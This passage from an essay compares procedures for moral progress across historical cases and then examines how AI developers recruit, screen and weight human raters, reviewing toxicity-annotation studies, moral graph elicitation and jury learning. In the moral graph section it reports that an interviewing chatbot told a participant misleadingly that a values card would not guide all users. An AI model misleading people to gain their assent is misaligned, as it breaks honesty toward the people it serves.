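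Kellogg objects that Kitcher relies too much on conversation. Nobody invited the suffragists to converse, and one commentator in Kitcher's book argues that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power. Kitcher can reply that he is describing what societies should do, and that past struggles were long and bloody partly because societies did not do this. The reply is fair, but it leaves open who would make a legislature hold the conversation, since the Mallorys got Virginia's attention by suing.

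### Cases chosen in hindsight

Anyone can make a rule look good by choosing the cases afterward. Kitcher starts from agreed examples of progress and looks for the procedure they had in common. He advises readers to simplify the history and "focus only on the heroes." But a feature common to successful reforms may be just as common among failures. Gosney and Popenoe also held inquiries, consulted experts, and considered themselves humane reformers. Sterilization is a useful case to include because it was a reform that went wrong.

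Some bias remains. Slavery, sterilization and the cutting of girls all involve doing something serious to people without their agreement. In each case the answer counted as right is to stop, so a rule that suspends a treatment when people complain about it was bound to do well on these cases.

Compulsory vaccination is a harder test. England required parents to have their infants vaccinated against smallpox from 1853, and many parents resisted, some because they believed the vaccine had injured their children. A royal commission studied the question from 1889 to 1896. It concluded that vaccination protected people but recommended against punishing parents repeatedly, and in 1898 Parliament let conscientious objectors opt out. The complaints justified the inquiry. But the complaint rule, as stated, would also have suspended compulsion for the seven years the inquiry took, and an unvaccinated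 child could catch smallpox and infect others. The rule is safest where waiting could harm only the person who asked to wait.

A related worry is that successful reforms shape the standards by which people later judge them. Women got the vote, later generations grew up with it, and opposition came to seem absurd. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* describes how this can happen: the more a society builds on a change, the more the change seems part of what "progress" means. If the suffragists had lost, the rules might now score differently on a similar test.

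However, the eugenicists won in the Supreme Court and controlled the policy for decades, and people still came to condemn what they did, so winning does not explain everything. One can also check each side's factual claims without assuming that either was morally right. Runaways contradicted the claim that slaves were better off than free workers, Vivian Buck's school record contradicted the witness who doubted that she was normal, and turnout in New Zealand contradicted what opponents of suffrage inferred from women's silence. The people who had discounted affected people's testimony got these facts wrong, whichever side later won.

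Neither side has won the dispute over female genital cutting in The Gambia, and this kind of check counts against the most sweeping claims of both defenders and critics.

### Slaveholders, taxpayers and people who cannot speak

Abolition would cost some slaveholders most of what they owned, so weighting by stakes might seem to favor the rich. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Fung and Gray report that the political scientist Robert Dahl called the all-affected principle probably the best general principle of inclusion, but worried that it would give more voice to people who paid more tax.

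Angell and Huseby reply that the size of an interest does not depend on the money involved. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. They also assume a moral filter that excludes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. The filter would exclude a planter's interest in owning people, but whoever applies it that way has already decided slavery is wrong.

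Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a similar problem because they measure stakes by a theory of justice. They think any other measure would sometimes work against justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that measuring stakes this way settles the disagreement before anyone has voted.

For slavery, a simpler comparison avoids this circularity. Almost any planter would have given up his whole estate rather than become a slave on it. By his own standards, a person's liberty was worth more than a plantation, so he could see without a theory of justice that his slaves had more at stake than he did. The comparison works less well when the stakes are close or different in kind, as when a Gambian mother's standing among her neighbors is weighed against harm to her daughter's body.

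Requiring everyone's agreement would not solve the problem either. Under Farzulla's axiom of consent, nobody with a stake may be bound by a decision they did not authorize. Slavery fails that test, but so would abolition if a slaveholder refused to authorize it. If every affected person has a veto, the existing arrangement tends to continue.

People who cannot speak for themselves need someone to speak for them. Goodin says a good guardian must know what is in the person's interests and be willing to act on it. Carrie Buck's guardian, who cooperated with the superintendent, failed at least the second requirement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also limit who counts as needing a trustee. They would judge competence only by publicly defensible measures, such as age for children, which would rule out a probation officer's remark about Willie Mallory's nerves. They would give most or all of the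 usual civil rights to people with milder cognitive disabilities.

For a young girl, the best available witnesses may be women who were cut at the same age. They disagree, but a trustee can see that waiting leaves the girl more options without knowing which group she would join.

### The best of the five

The complaint rule does best. Stakes weighting gets as many cases right, but only with careful choices about whose testimony to believe and how to divide up the decision. The complaint rule can work from one credible report, so it does not need a fair survey, which the people in power may not want to conduct.

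The two rules also work well together, because complaints are a good reason to start an inquiry and stakes help decide what should stop in the meantime. Children in the next street have a stake in whether vaccination is suspended, since they may catch smallpox, but postponing a patient's sterilization does little harm to anyone else. Stakes weighting also gives a firm answer on the vote, which the complaint rule does not.

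The scores themselves are very weak evidence for this conclusion. A rule that decided by tossing a coin would get at least three of the four cases right 31 percent of the time. With five such rules, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 85 percent. One could also have chosen many other practices, and some of the scores depend on disputable judgments about who was affected.

The better reason to prefer the complaint rule is that when people risk punishment for complaining, their complaints are some evidence and their contentment is almost none. Also, when a treatment is permanent and can safely be delayed, acting too early does more harm than investigating first. Both conditions held for sterilization, and anyone could have seen this in 1934 without knowing how later generations would judge it.

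## What changes when AI raters are chosen for their experience

Companies that train AI systems also choose whose moral judgments count when they hire raters, the people who judge text or AI answers. Typically, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a model to predict those choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Developers train filters for toxic comments more directly, on comments that raters have marked as toxic or harmless. They also use ratings to test how often a finished system agrees with people.

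Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label from Somewhere* that developers usually settle disagreements among raters by majority vote, by averaging, or by letting an expert decide. This works well when someone can look up the answer. If nine raters say a photo shows a cat and one says it shows a dog, the tenth probably wasn't paying attention. But no one can look up whether a joke demeans disabled people. A rater who disagrees with everyone else may have been careless or noticed something the others missed, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

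Majority voting also gives small groups little influence. If a group makes up 5 percent of raters, about 77 percent of five-person panels will include none of its members. One remedy is lived-experience screening, or recruiting raters because they report direct experience of what they will judge.

### Raters from the groups that comments target

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments five times. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers chose the rest without regard to identity.

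Applicants had to score at least 75 percent on a test of sample comments. The researchers left out ambiguous comments about the two groups, because including them would have meant deciding the correct answers in advance.

On average, the pools differed only slightly. LGBTQ raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were less than 5 percent higher than control raters' odds, and African American raters did not differ detectably from the control pool. African American raters had about 40 percent higher odds than control raters of seeing a threat, but about 6 percent lower odds of seeing an insult.

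The pools disagreed more on individual comments than these averages suggest, and in both directions. On about 12 percent of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. With five raters per pool, chance would produce some gaps this large, and comments about identity may divide any two sets of people, but some examples look like more than chance. One commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who had shot two police officers mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he was white. All the control raters found this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black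 and the victims were white. All the African American raters found this toxic, and none of the control raters did.

The researchers then trained a filter on each pool's ratings and scored it by the chance that it would rank a toxic comment above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a standard set of test cases, the filter trained on LGBTQ raters' ratings scored 0.79, the control filter 0.75 and the African American raters' filter 0.71. On a set of news comments the order reversed, with the LGBTQ raters' filter at 0.87, the control at 0.90 and the African American raters' filter at 0.91. Goyal and colleagues point out that both test sets had been labeled by other raters, whose judgments in effect decided which filter was best.

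Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to estimate how a targeted group would rate a post even when few of its members had rated it. One model predicts which group the post targets. Another predicts how particular people would rate it, using their demographic details and their answers to questions about life online. Together they produce an estimate of the targeted group's rating, and a human moderator can then review posts where it differs from the majority's. On a scale from 0 to 4, the estimates of the group's average rating were off by 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that did not use information about the raters. In a check of 100 posts, the system identified exactly the right targets 58 percent of the time.

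The experiment tested whether a model can predict the group's ratings, but not whether the majority is wrong when it disagrees with the group. For that, Fleisig and colleagues rely on the argument that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge harm, because it affects them most and they probably have the most relevant experience. They also warn against using predicted ratings as a substitute for recruiting members of the group. A prediction is not testimony, because the people it describes may never have seen the post.

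### How little a group label says about one rater

The pools differed so little partly because people within a group disagree with each other. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two raters agreed about 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

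Wang and colleagues write a person's rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = c + d + e

Here c is how people in general see the text, d is the shift typical of the rater's group, and e is everything particular to that person. Averaging the ratings of n people from the same group leaves d unchanged but divides the variance of e by n, so group differences that are invisible in one person's answer can show up in an average. The researchers found this pattern when they gave AI models the raters' demographic details and told them to reason about how those details mattered. Accuracy at predicting an individual's rating rose only from 58.7 to 58.8 percent, where guessing would score 50, while accuracy at predicting the whole population's view rose from 67.3 to 69.0 percent.

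A developer who wants a group's view therefore needs many raters from it. Suppose 36 percent of one group and 30 percent of another find a post offensive. The developer would need about 960 raters from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference on a single post. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse of women in Africa and the Levant, used only women as raters, but assigned just two of them and one expert to each language. Three women are too few to show how women in general would rate the posts, though their knowledge of the local language may still have been a good reason to choose them.

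A person's past ratings predict their later ones better than demographic information does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual ratings and found that including each rater's gender, age, race and education hardly helped. Training on the rater's own earlier ratings helped much more.

Studies also disagree about whether groups differ at all. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) asked 109 Americans to rate possible harms from AI and found no significant differences by gender, race or age. However, the raters' agreement was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the ratings could easily hide a modest difference. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers from 1,095 Americans and Germans, and found that men rated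 the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. In an earlier study of Wikipedia comments, which Goyal and colleagues cite, women gave lower toxicity ratings than men. Which group gives higher ratings appears to depend on the material and on which men and women answer.

The choice of raters still affects the resulting AI system. The study of Americans and Germans also trained models on different groups' preferences, and the models behaved differently.

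### Disabled raters and AI models

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate social media comments on a ten-point scale. The researchers had labeled 175 comments ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 not ableist. They also gave the comments to four AI models, all since replaced.

| | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
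|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled raters did. The gap between people and AI was widest on remarks that sound kind. A comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart got an average toxicity score of 9.67 from disabled raters and 3.80 from GPT-4.

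The way the researchers found the comments probably enlarged these gaps. They searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called something ableist or offensive, and added accounts from earlier research, so most of the comments had already offended a disabled person. A remark that shocks non-disabled people but doesn't bother disabled people would rarely turn up in such a search.

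Disabled raters matched the non-disabled raters on the 25 other comments, so they did not simply score everything higher, although many of those comments were easy cases. They also distinguished using a slur from objecting to one. They gave an average ableism score of 1.33 to a post explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, whereas Claude gave it 6.6. A filter that used Claude's score might delete disabled people's own complaints.

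The raters' explanations are better evidence of special knowledge than their scores. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light. Claude replied vaguely that the comment reflected a misunderstanding of disability. A disabled rater explained that many legally blind people have partial sight. Anyone can check that fact, and it shows why the comment is wrong without relying on how the rater felt about it.

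### Screening raters or asking about their lives

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, compared screening raters for lived experience with getting them to think about their own experience just before they started work. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom reported experience relevant to the posts they would judge. Within each half, some raters first had a guided conversation with an AI system and the others went straight to the posts.

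The researchers created 30 ambiguous posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. The posts contained no slurs or threats. Someone unfamiliar with the subject would see an ordinary opinion, but members of the targeted group might read them differently. One example is "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Each rater judged the ten posts on one subject, scored their harm from 1 to 5, explained their judgments in at least 50 words, and scored how relevant their own identity or experience felt.

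Raters began the conversation by reading a short scene, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. The AI system then asked them about their own lives, one question at a time, for up to five turns. It wrote up their answers as a first-person account, which they could reread while rating.

| | Number of raters | Felt relevance (1–5) | Harm rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, conversation | 30 | 3.51 | 3.16 |
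| Experience, no conversation | 22 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| No experience, conversation | 30 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| No experience, no conversation | 22 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Raters screened for relevant experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than other raters did (3.38 against 2.97), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = .61). Averaging the cells in the table gives harm ratings of about 3.04 and 2.91. With 52 raters in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

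The screening questions were also crude. For the posts on religion, raters counted as having experience if they belonged to a minority religion. Six of the twelve who qualified were Muslim, three were Hindu and three were Buddhist, though the posts mentioned halal butchers, praying five times a day and Islamophobia. One post was about female genital mutilation, but raters were not asked whether they had undergone it. For the posts on gender, any woman qualified, even to judge a post about transgender people. In the group without experience, 7 of the 52 raters later said they had direct experience of the subject. The result is therefore evidence against screening by broad categories, but weaker evidence against recruiting people who have experienced the particular thing a post is about.

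The conversation had a clearer effect. It raised felt relevance from 2.94 to 3.35 and harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). The share of ratings at "clearly harmful" rose from 9.5 to 17.3 percent. The increase was larger among raters without the screened experience. After the conversation, those raters found the posts about as relevant to themselves as experienced raters did without the conversation. Many drew on a part of their lives that the screening had not covered. Some raters of the gender posts wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

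Overall agreement fell from 0.111 to 0.066 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Both figures are close to zero, as expected for posts designed to divide readers. The drop came from the posts on religion and gender, which had 24 raters each. Agreement rose slightly on immigration, which had 56 raters, from 0.082 to 0.096.

Munir and colleagues caution that two explanations fit the higher harm ratings equally well. The conversation may have brought relevant experience to mind, or raters may have inferred that the researchers wanted them to find harm, which would be an interviewer effect. The researchers think the lower agreement counts against an interviewer effect, which should have made the ratings more alike if it influenced every rater. But agreement would also fall if it influenced only some of them. The results by subject are also mixed. On posts purely about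 religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 without the ratings spreading out, which an interviewer effect could easily produce. On posts purely about gender, the average hardly changed but the ratings spread out, which is harder to explain that way.

The comparison would have been better if the control group had had an equally long conversation about something unrelated, such as their commute. The researchers warn that anyone who can reliably shift harm ratings could use the method to get the ratings they want.

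The study also analyzed 240 written explanations from 24 of the raters. After the conversation, 51 percent based the judgment on the rater's own experience, group membership or familiarity with this kind of talk, up from 21 percent without it. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41 to 12.5 percent. Experience did not always make raters harsher. Several said they had never encountered the hostile meaning in their own lives and took this as a reason to read the post as harmless.

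Some of this reflection was shallow. Of the 12 raters in this sample who had the conversation, two ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Five of the 12 first-person accounts contained something that the rater's answers did not support. Former slaves who dictated their stories to white editors had a similar problem, but these raters could at least review the text before they started work.

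### Raters who explain their judgments

Arzberger and colleagues asked raters to reflect while rating. Thirty raters judged the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skin care. They then highlighted passages, marked which parts of their identity had shaped their reaction, and explained how. Five also gave interviews.

The explanations often included details that a demographic form would have missed. The skin care advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve." A Black woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Someone who knew only their race and gender could not have predicted these answers and might well have guessed the reverse.

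Reflection also changed some minds. One rater first called the job advertisement "very fair," then noticed that it required native English speakers and would exclude fluent bilingual people. She had good reason to reconsider, because she had overlooked a fact about the text. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't rule out that she would have noticed the same thing if simply asked to reread the advertisement. Other raters described the limits of their experience, including one who admitted that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

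This kind of work is demanding. The raters spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, and some found it painful to revisit memories of discrimination. Others wrote almost nothing, and Arzberger and colleagues suspect that some answers were performative.

Rating abuse can be worse for people in the group it targets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends recruiting them only with proper pay, clear warnings, mental health support and a real choice about taking part, because repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms them. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a community study of AI harms, said that queer raters in hostile regions cannot explain why the work distresses them without risking their safety. Fleisig and colleagues also note that members of a persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves safely. Screening raters for lived experience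 therefore tends to miss the people with the most to fear, just as published slave narratives came mostly from people who had escaped from states near the North.

### Different ratings and correct ratings

All these experiments compare raters with other raters. If disabled people score a comment at 7 and others score it at 6, the gap doesn't show whether the disabled raters recognized a harm that the others missed or read hostility into a clumsy remark.

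Goyal and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which ordinary raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist. The word "mislabel" assumes that the activists were right. Activists are a natural choice of standard if, as Toole argues, people achieve a standpoint through work and shared reflection. But Goyal and colleagues also cite a later finding that a filter trained on experts' labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist almost twice as often as tweets associated with white users. Nor is seeing more harm a reliable sign of insight, since the activists saw less racism and sexism than ordinary raters, while Phutane's disabled raters saw more ableism than non-disabled people.

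Researchers could still check parts of a rating. Some parts depend on ordinary facts, such as whether blind people can have partial sight. Others depend on feelings, and a good survey of autistic people would show whether a remark hurts most of them. Even Dror, who doubts that the oppressed have special knowledge, makes an exception for claims of this kind. These checks don't settle whether a platform should delete the remark, because that also depends on what other people would lose if it were deleted.

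Goyal et al. and Phutane et al. both defined a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion." Under this definition, a toxicity rating is a prediction, which researchers could test by recording who leaves real discussions after which comments. If disabled raters predicted better than other raters when disabled people would leave, this would be evidence that they know more about the effects of these comments, and don't just rate them differently. It still would not determine how many departures justify removing a comment.

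*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) measures how closely AI models match the ratings of people with a given background, but explicitly takes no position on whether a model should represent an average user or several different groups. A developer who gives more weight to raters with more at stake or direct experience needs a moral argument for doing so, which a measured gap between two groups' ratings does not provide.

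## Ways to choose and weight raters on moral questions

A developer who wants affected people's judgments to count more must decide who is affected and how much extra weight to give them. Majority voting avoids both decisions but leaves small groups with almost no influence. One alternative is meant to give more influence to people with relevant experience without anyone deciding beforehand whose experience is relevant.

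### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, in which people judge one another's values instead of voting for their own. A value here is something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second counts as a value.

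The process starts with a question someone might ask a chatbot. In one of the trial's scenarios, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. An interviewing chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people begin with a slogan, so the interviewer asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, when they faced a similar choice, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then writes a "values card," a title with a short list of things to consider, which the participant can correct. The system merges cards that express the same value.

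Next, GPT-4 writes stories about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. Participants say whether the person has become wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If most say yes, the system adds an arrow to the moral graph from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation.

PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then selects the winning values. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from values with high scores. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. B and C have each won one comparison, but with PageRank's usual settings A scores 0.18, B 0.34 and C 0.47, because C beat a value that had beaten another. A value that few people would have named can therefore win if those who compare it with more popular ones find it wiser.

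Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the abortion question, one about a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. Their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value's position was fair.

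These participants judged only the process. An earlier report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, acknowledges that none of them had used a model trained on the graph and that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has real consequences.

The stories are a bigger weakness, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom and then asked participants whether it was one. They concede that a convincing story might sway people. Showing half the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction would reveal how much the storytelling affects their answers.

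### Did experience rise to the top?

According to the paper's abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, without anyone defining the experts in advance. If this effect were reliable, a developer could give experience appropriate weight without screening raters for it.

The evidence comes from one value in one scenario. The researchers used a language model to search the interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60, who had given 20 different values in total. The most common was "Informed Autonomy," given by 22 percent of them, or about 13 people. As the researchers added more participants' votes, this value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

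About 47 of the 60 experienced participants had therefore given some other value. To show that "Informed Autonomy" reflected their experience, one would also need to know how often everyone else gave it. And the search could find only people who chose to tell a chatbot about an abortion. The result shows that PageRank and a simple count can disagree, and that the difference can favor a value common among people with experience, but not that this happens often.

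A transcript in the paper's appendix shows that experience can also support the opposite view. One participant began by calling abortion murder. When the interviewer asked about past decisions, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college and said they would have chosen an abortion then, but had since matured in their faith. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence," ended up below one called "Faith-anchored personal growth." This participant also had relevant experience, so the method let the other participants decide between people who had it, rather than simply deferring to experience.

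The same participant did not want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow their own religions. The interviewer replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users." This was misleading, because the trial was meant to find values for one model that everyone could use. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians."

Klingefjord and colleagues planned to train a model on a larger graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as work in progress, and Klingefjord's grant page, *Wise AI*, gives generating synthetic data as the next step. If a language model supplies the values, the graph can include affected people's experience only to the extent that the model has already learned about it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues,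 2025) returns to the method, using the 2024 trial as its example, and calls approaches of this type "still mostly theoretical." The claim about expertise still appears to rest on "Informed Autonomy."

### Appointing a simulated jury

Jury learning, by contrast, requires the developer to state whose judgments count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) start with a dataset that records who gave each rating, and train a model to predict how each rater would rate a comment that none of them has seen. The developer then sets the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, divided evenly among white, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American or Pacific Islander jurors.

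The system fills a jury with raters from the dataset who match the required make-up, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up and takes the median result, so that one unusual draw does not determine the outcome. The developer can choose different jurors for different subjects, for instance members of religious groups when a comment is about religion. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

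Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging whether comments were toxic. Their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. A model that predicted each juror's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made one prediction for everyone.

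The 14 percent measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new decisions were better. Also, if a dataset contains only a few non-binary raters, giving them many more jury seats means repeatedly using predictions about the same few people.

The method's advantage is that critics can see the choice of jury and object to it. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes ordinary raters as an implicit jury. Moderators rarely choose its members, because they often rely on datasets that other people collected. But a developer who can choose the jury can also try different juries until one gives a convenient answer. The tool that finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision would make this easy. Developers could reduce the risk by letting someone else allot the jury seats, or by publishing the allotment before seeing any results.

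### Recruiting people who have worked out a view

Jury seats usually go to demographic groups. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that filling seats by demographic label does not ensure that jurors have a standpoint, because people have to achieve one, as Toole also holds.

Suppose a few raters recognize a phrase as hate speech because they have spent years discussing such language with other people it targets. Majority voting discards their ratings. Adding more raters with the same demographic label may not help, since the new raters may never have had those discussions. The developer loses the insight and becomes falsely confident that the group has been heard.

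The problem also arises with matters of fact. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who sees that an AI system's answer could expose someone's identity, because she knows of another dataset that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about that dataset, so they see no risk and outvote her. If she could explain her judgment, they could check it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, advocacy groups and other civil society organizations to find raters. They also want raters to give reasons and to see the reasons of people who disagree, at least in writing. A developer who knows the raters' reasons can give less weight to a judgment that rests on a mistake and place more confidence in a conclusion that several people reached from different evidence.

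A developer who recruits raters through a single organization may determine their answers by the choice of organization, because affected people can disagree. Women in Massachusetts had organizations for and against women's suffrage, and Gambian women campaigned both for and against the ban on female genital cutting. An organization's leaders may also hold different views from the worst-affected members of their group. It would be safer to recruit through organizations that disagree with each other and to include some people who belong to none.

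Discussion also makes answers less independent, so raters could first judge alone, then read one another's reasons and judge again. The developer would keep both sets of ratings and could see which arguments changed people's minds.

### One hundred raters and one answer

Suppose 100 raters judge an AI system's answer, and 8 of them belong to the group it affects. Six of those eight flag the answer as harmful, as do 10 of the other 92.

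| | Flag the answer | Pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected raters | 6 | 2 |
| Other raters | 10 | 82 |
| Total, everyone counts once | 16 | 84 |
| Total, affected raters count 19 times | 124 | 120 |

Under majority voting, the answer passes by 84 to 16. If each affected rater's vote counts w times, flagging gets 6w + 10 votes and passing gets 2w + 82, so flagging wins only if w is more than 18.

Now suppose that another answer endorses a rule barring members of the same group from certain jobs for their own protection. Six of the eight affected raters approve, along with 10 of the others. If all votes counted equally, the answer would lose by 84 to 16. With the weight of 19 that the developer adopted to protect the group, it wins by 124 to 120, although two people whom the rule would bind object. At this weight, seven affected raters who agreed could outvote everyone else in the sample. A majority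 of a group might realistically approve of a restriction on its own members, since most cut women in The Gambia favor cutting.

A single rater can also change the required weight a great deal. If one of the six who flagged the first answer had passed it instead, each affected rater would have to count more than 36 times. If the group had split four to four, no weight would have been enough.

Heavy weights also waste most of the other raters' answers. A standard approximation for the effective number of raters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 244² / 2,980, or about 20. The developer paid 100 people for a result about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted people.

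The developer does not need to weight raters if objections trigger a review. Suppose someone must review any answer that at least two of the eight affected raters object to. The first answer goes to review because six flagged it, and the answer endorsing the restriction also goes to review because two affected raters objected. The rule therefore protects a minority within the group as well as the group itself.

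The number of objections required to send an answer to review matters a lot. Suppose eight affected raters judge each answer independently, and each mistakenly objects to a harmless answer 5 percent of the time. Requiring one objection would send 34 percent of harmless answers to review, while requiring two would send 6 percent. If each rater objected to harmful answers half the time, requiring two objections would still catch 96 percent of them. But if raters were afraid and objected to harmful answers only 10 percent of the time, requiring two would catch just 19 percent, so a developer cannot treat silence as approval without knowing whether raters feel free to speak.

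Requiring two objections would miss a harm that only one of the eight can notice. So a single objection could also trigger a review if it names a checkable fact, as it would for the evaluator who knew about the other dataset.

Someone still has to judge the answer, and a review by the people who wrote it may change nothing. The reviewer should see the objectors' reasons, have no stake in keeping the answer, and record what happened. Leaving an answer out during the review usually does little harm if the developer is collecting training data. It may do more harm if users are waiting for medical information, so the developer needs to decide beforehand which answers to hold back.

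### What developers disclose

In ordinary preference training, according to Klingefjord and colleagues, a small number of paid contractors compare answers, following instructions from even fewer of the developer's employees. Companies publish rules for their models' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Readers can criticize these rules, but to judge how much affected people could influence a model, they would also need to know who rated its answers and which objections the company overruled.

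Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that dataset documentation also commonly leaves this out and reports only the combined label. In the example above, a reader would learn that the first answer passed, but not that three-quarters of the affected raters had flagged it.

Developers have sometimes asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which people proposed principles for a chatbot on the online platform Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The method favors statements that have support across groups with different opinions. This keeps one faction from controlling the result, but it also works against a small group with an unusual problem. In the 100-rater example, 75 percent of affected raters object but only 11 percent of the others do, so the objection would not count as broadly shared. Principles that do attract broad agreement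 can be vague, such as "The AI should be fun," which Klingefjord and colleagues quote.

OpenAI funded the moral graph trial through the Democratic Inputs to AI program. The trial sampled the general public, so a group that makes up 8 percent of Americans would have had about 40 of the 500 places, spread over three scenarios. A sample like this is reasonable for finding out what Americans value, but not for learning about a problem that mainly affects that group.

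These projects collect views before the developer acts. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment also depends on whether affected communities can later contest and reshape decisions. A review rule would give them one way to do this, if people outside the rater pool could also file objections.

### Choices that the historical cases suggest

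The sterilized Californians answered a survey by people who campaigned for sterilization. A developer that recruits and pays its own raters has a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because raters who want more work may try to please it. If it also drops raters who often disagree with the majority, affected raters have a reason to vote with the majority. An outside organization could recruit and pay the raters, and the developer could identify careless raters by asking questions with checkable answers instead of counting disagreements.

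Raters' anonymity is hard to protect because jury learning requires a record of which person gave each rating, and a dataset that lists the age, region, disability and religion of eight raters may identify them even without names. The outside organization could keep the individual records and release only totals for groups large enough to conceal each person's identity. Others would find it harder to check the analysis, but raters could be as candid as fugitives whose editors hid their names.

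A developer should also count the people who declined. Suppose it invites 40 affected people, 8 agree, and 6 of them flag an answer. That is 75 percent of those who took part, but the share of all 40 who would flag it could be from 15 to 95 percent. Opponents of suffrage in Massachusetts similarly lacked answers from women who stayed home, and assumed they were opposed or indifferent. A few short interviews with people who declined would show whether they were too busy, afraid, or unwilling to help the company.

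Raters' experience of alternatives also matters. Maimuna Baldeh considered her menstrual pain normal because nearly every woman around her had undergone cutting. A developer asking about a practice could record whether each rater has lived without it and, if so, whether that was by choice. It could also ask whether they would still accept the practice if they could refuse without consequences. Farzulla notes that a plain yes does not distinguish enthusiasm from reluctant acceptance, or from agreement given because the other options were unacceptable.

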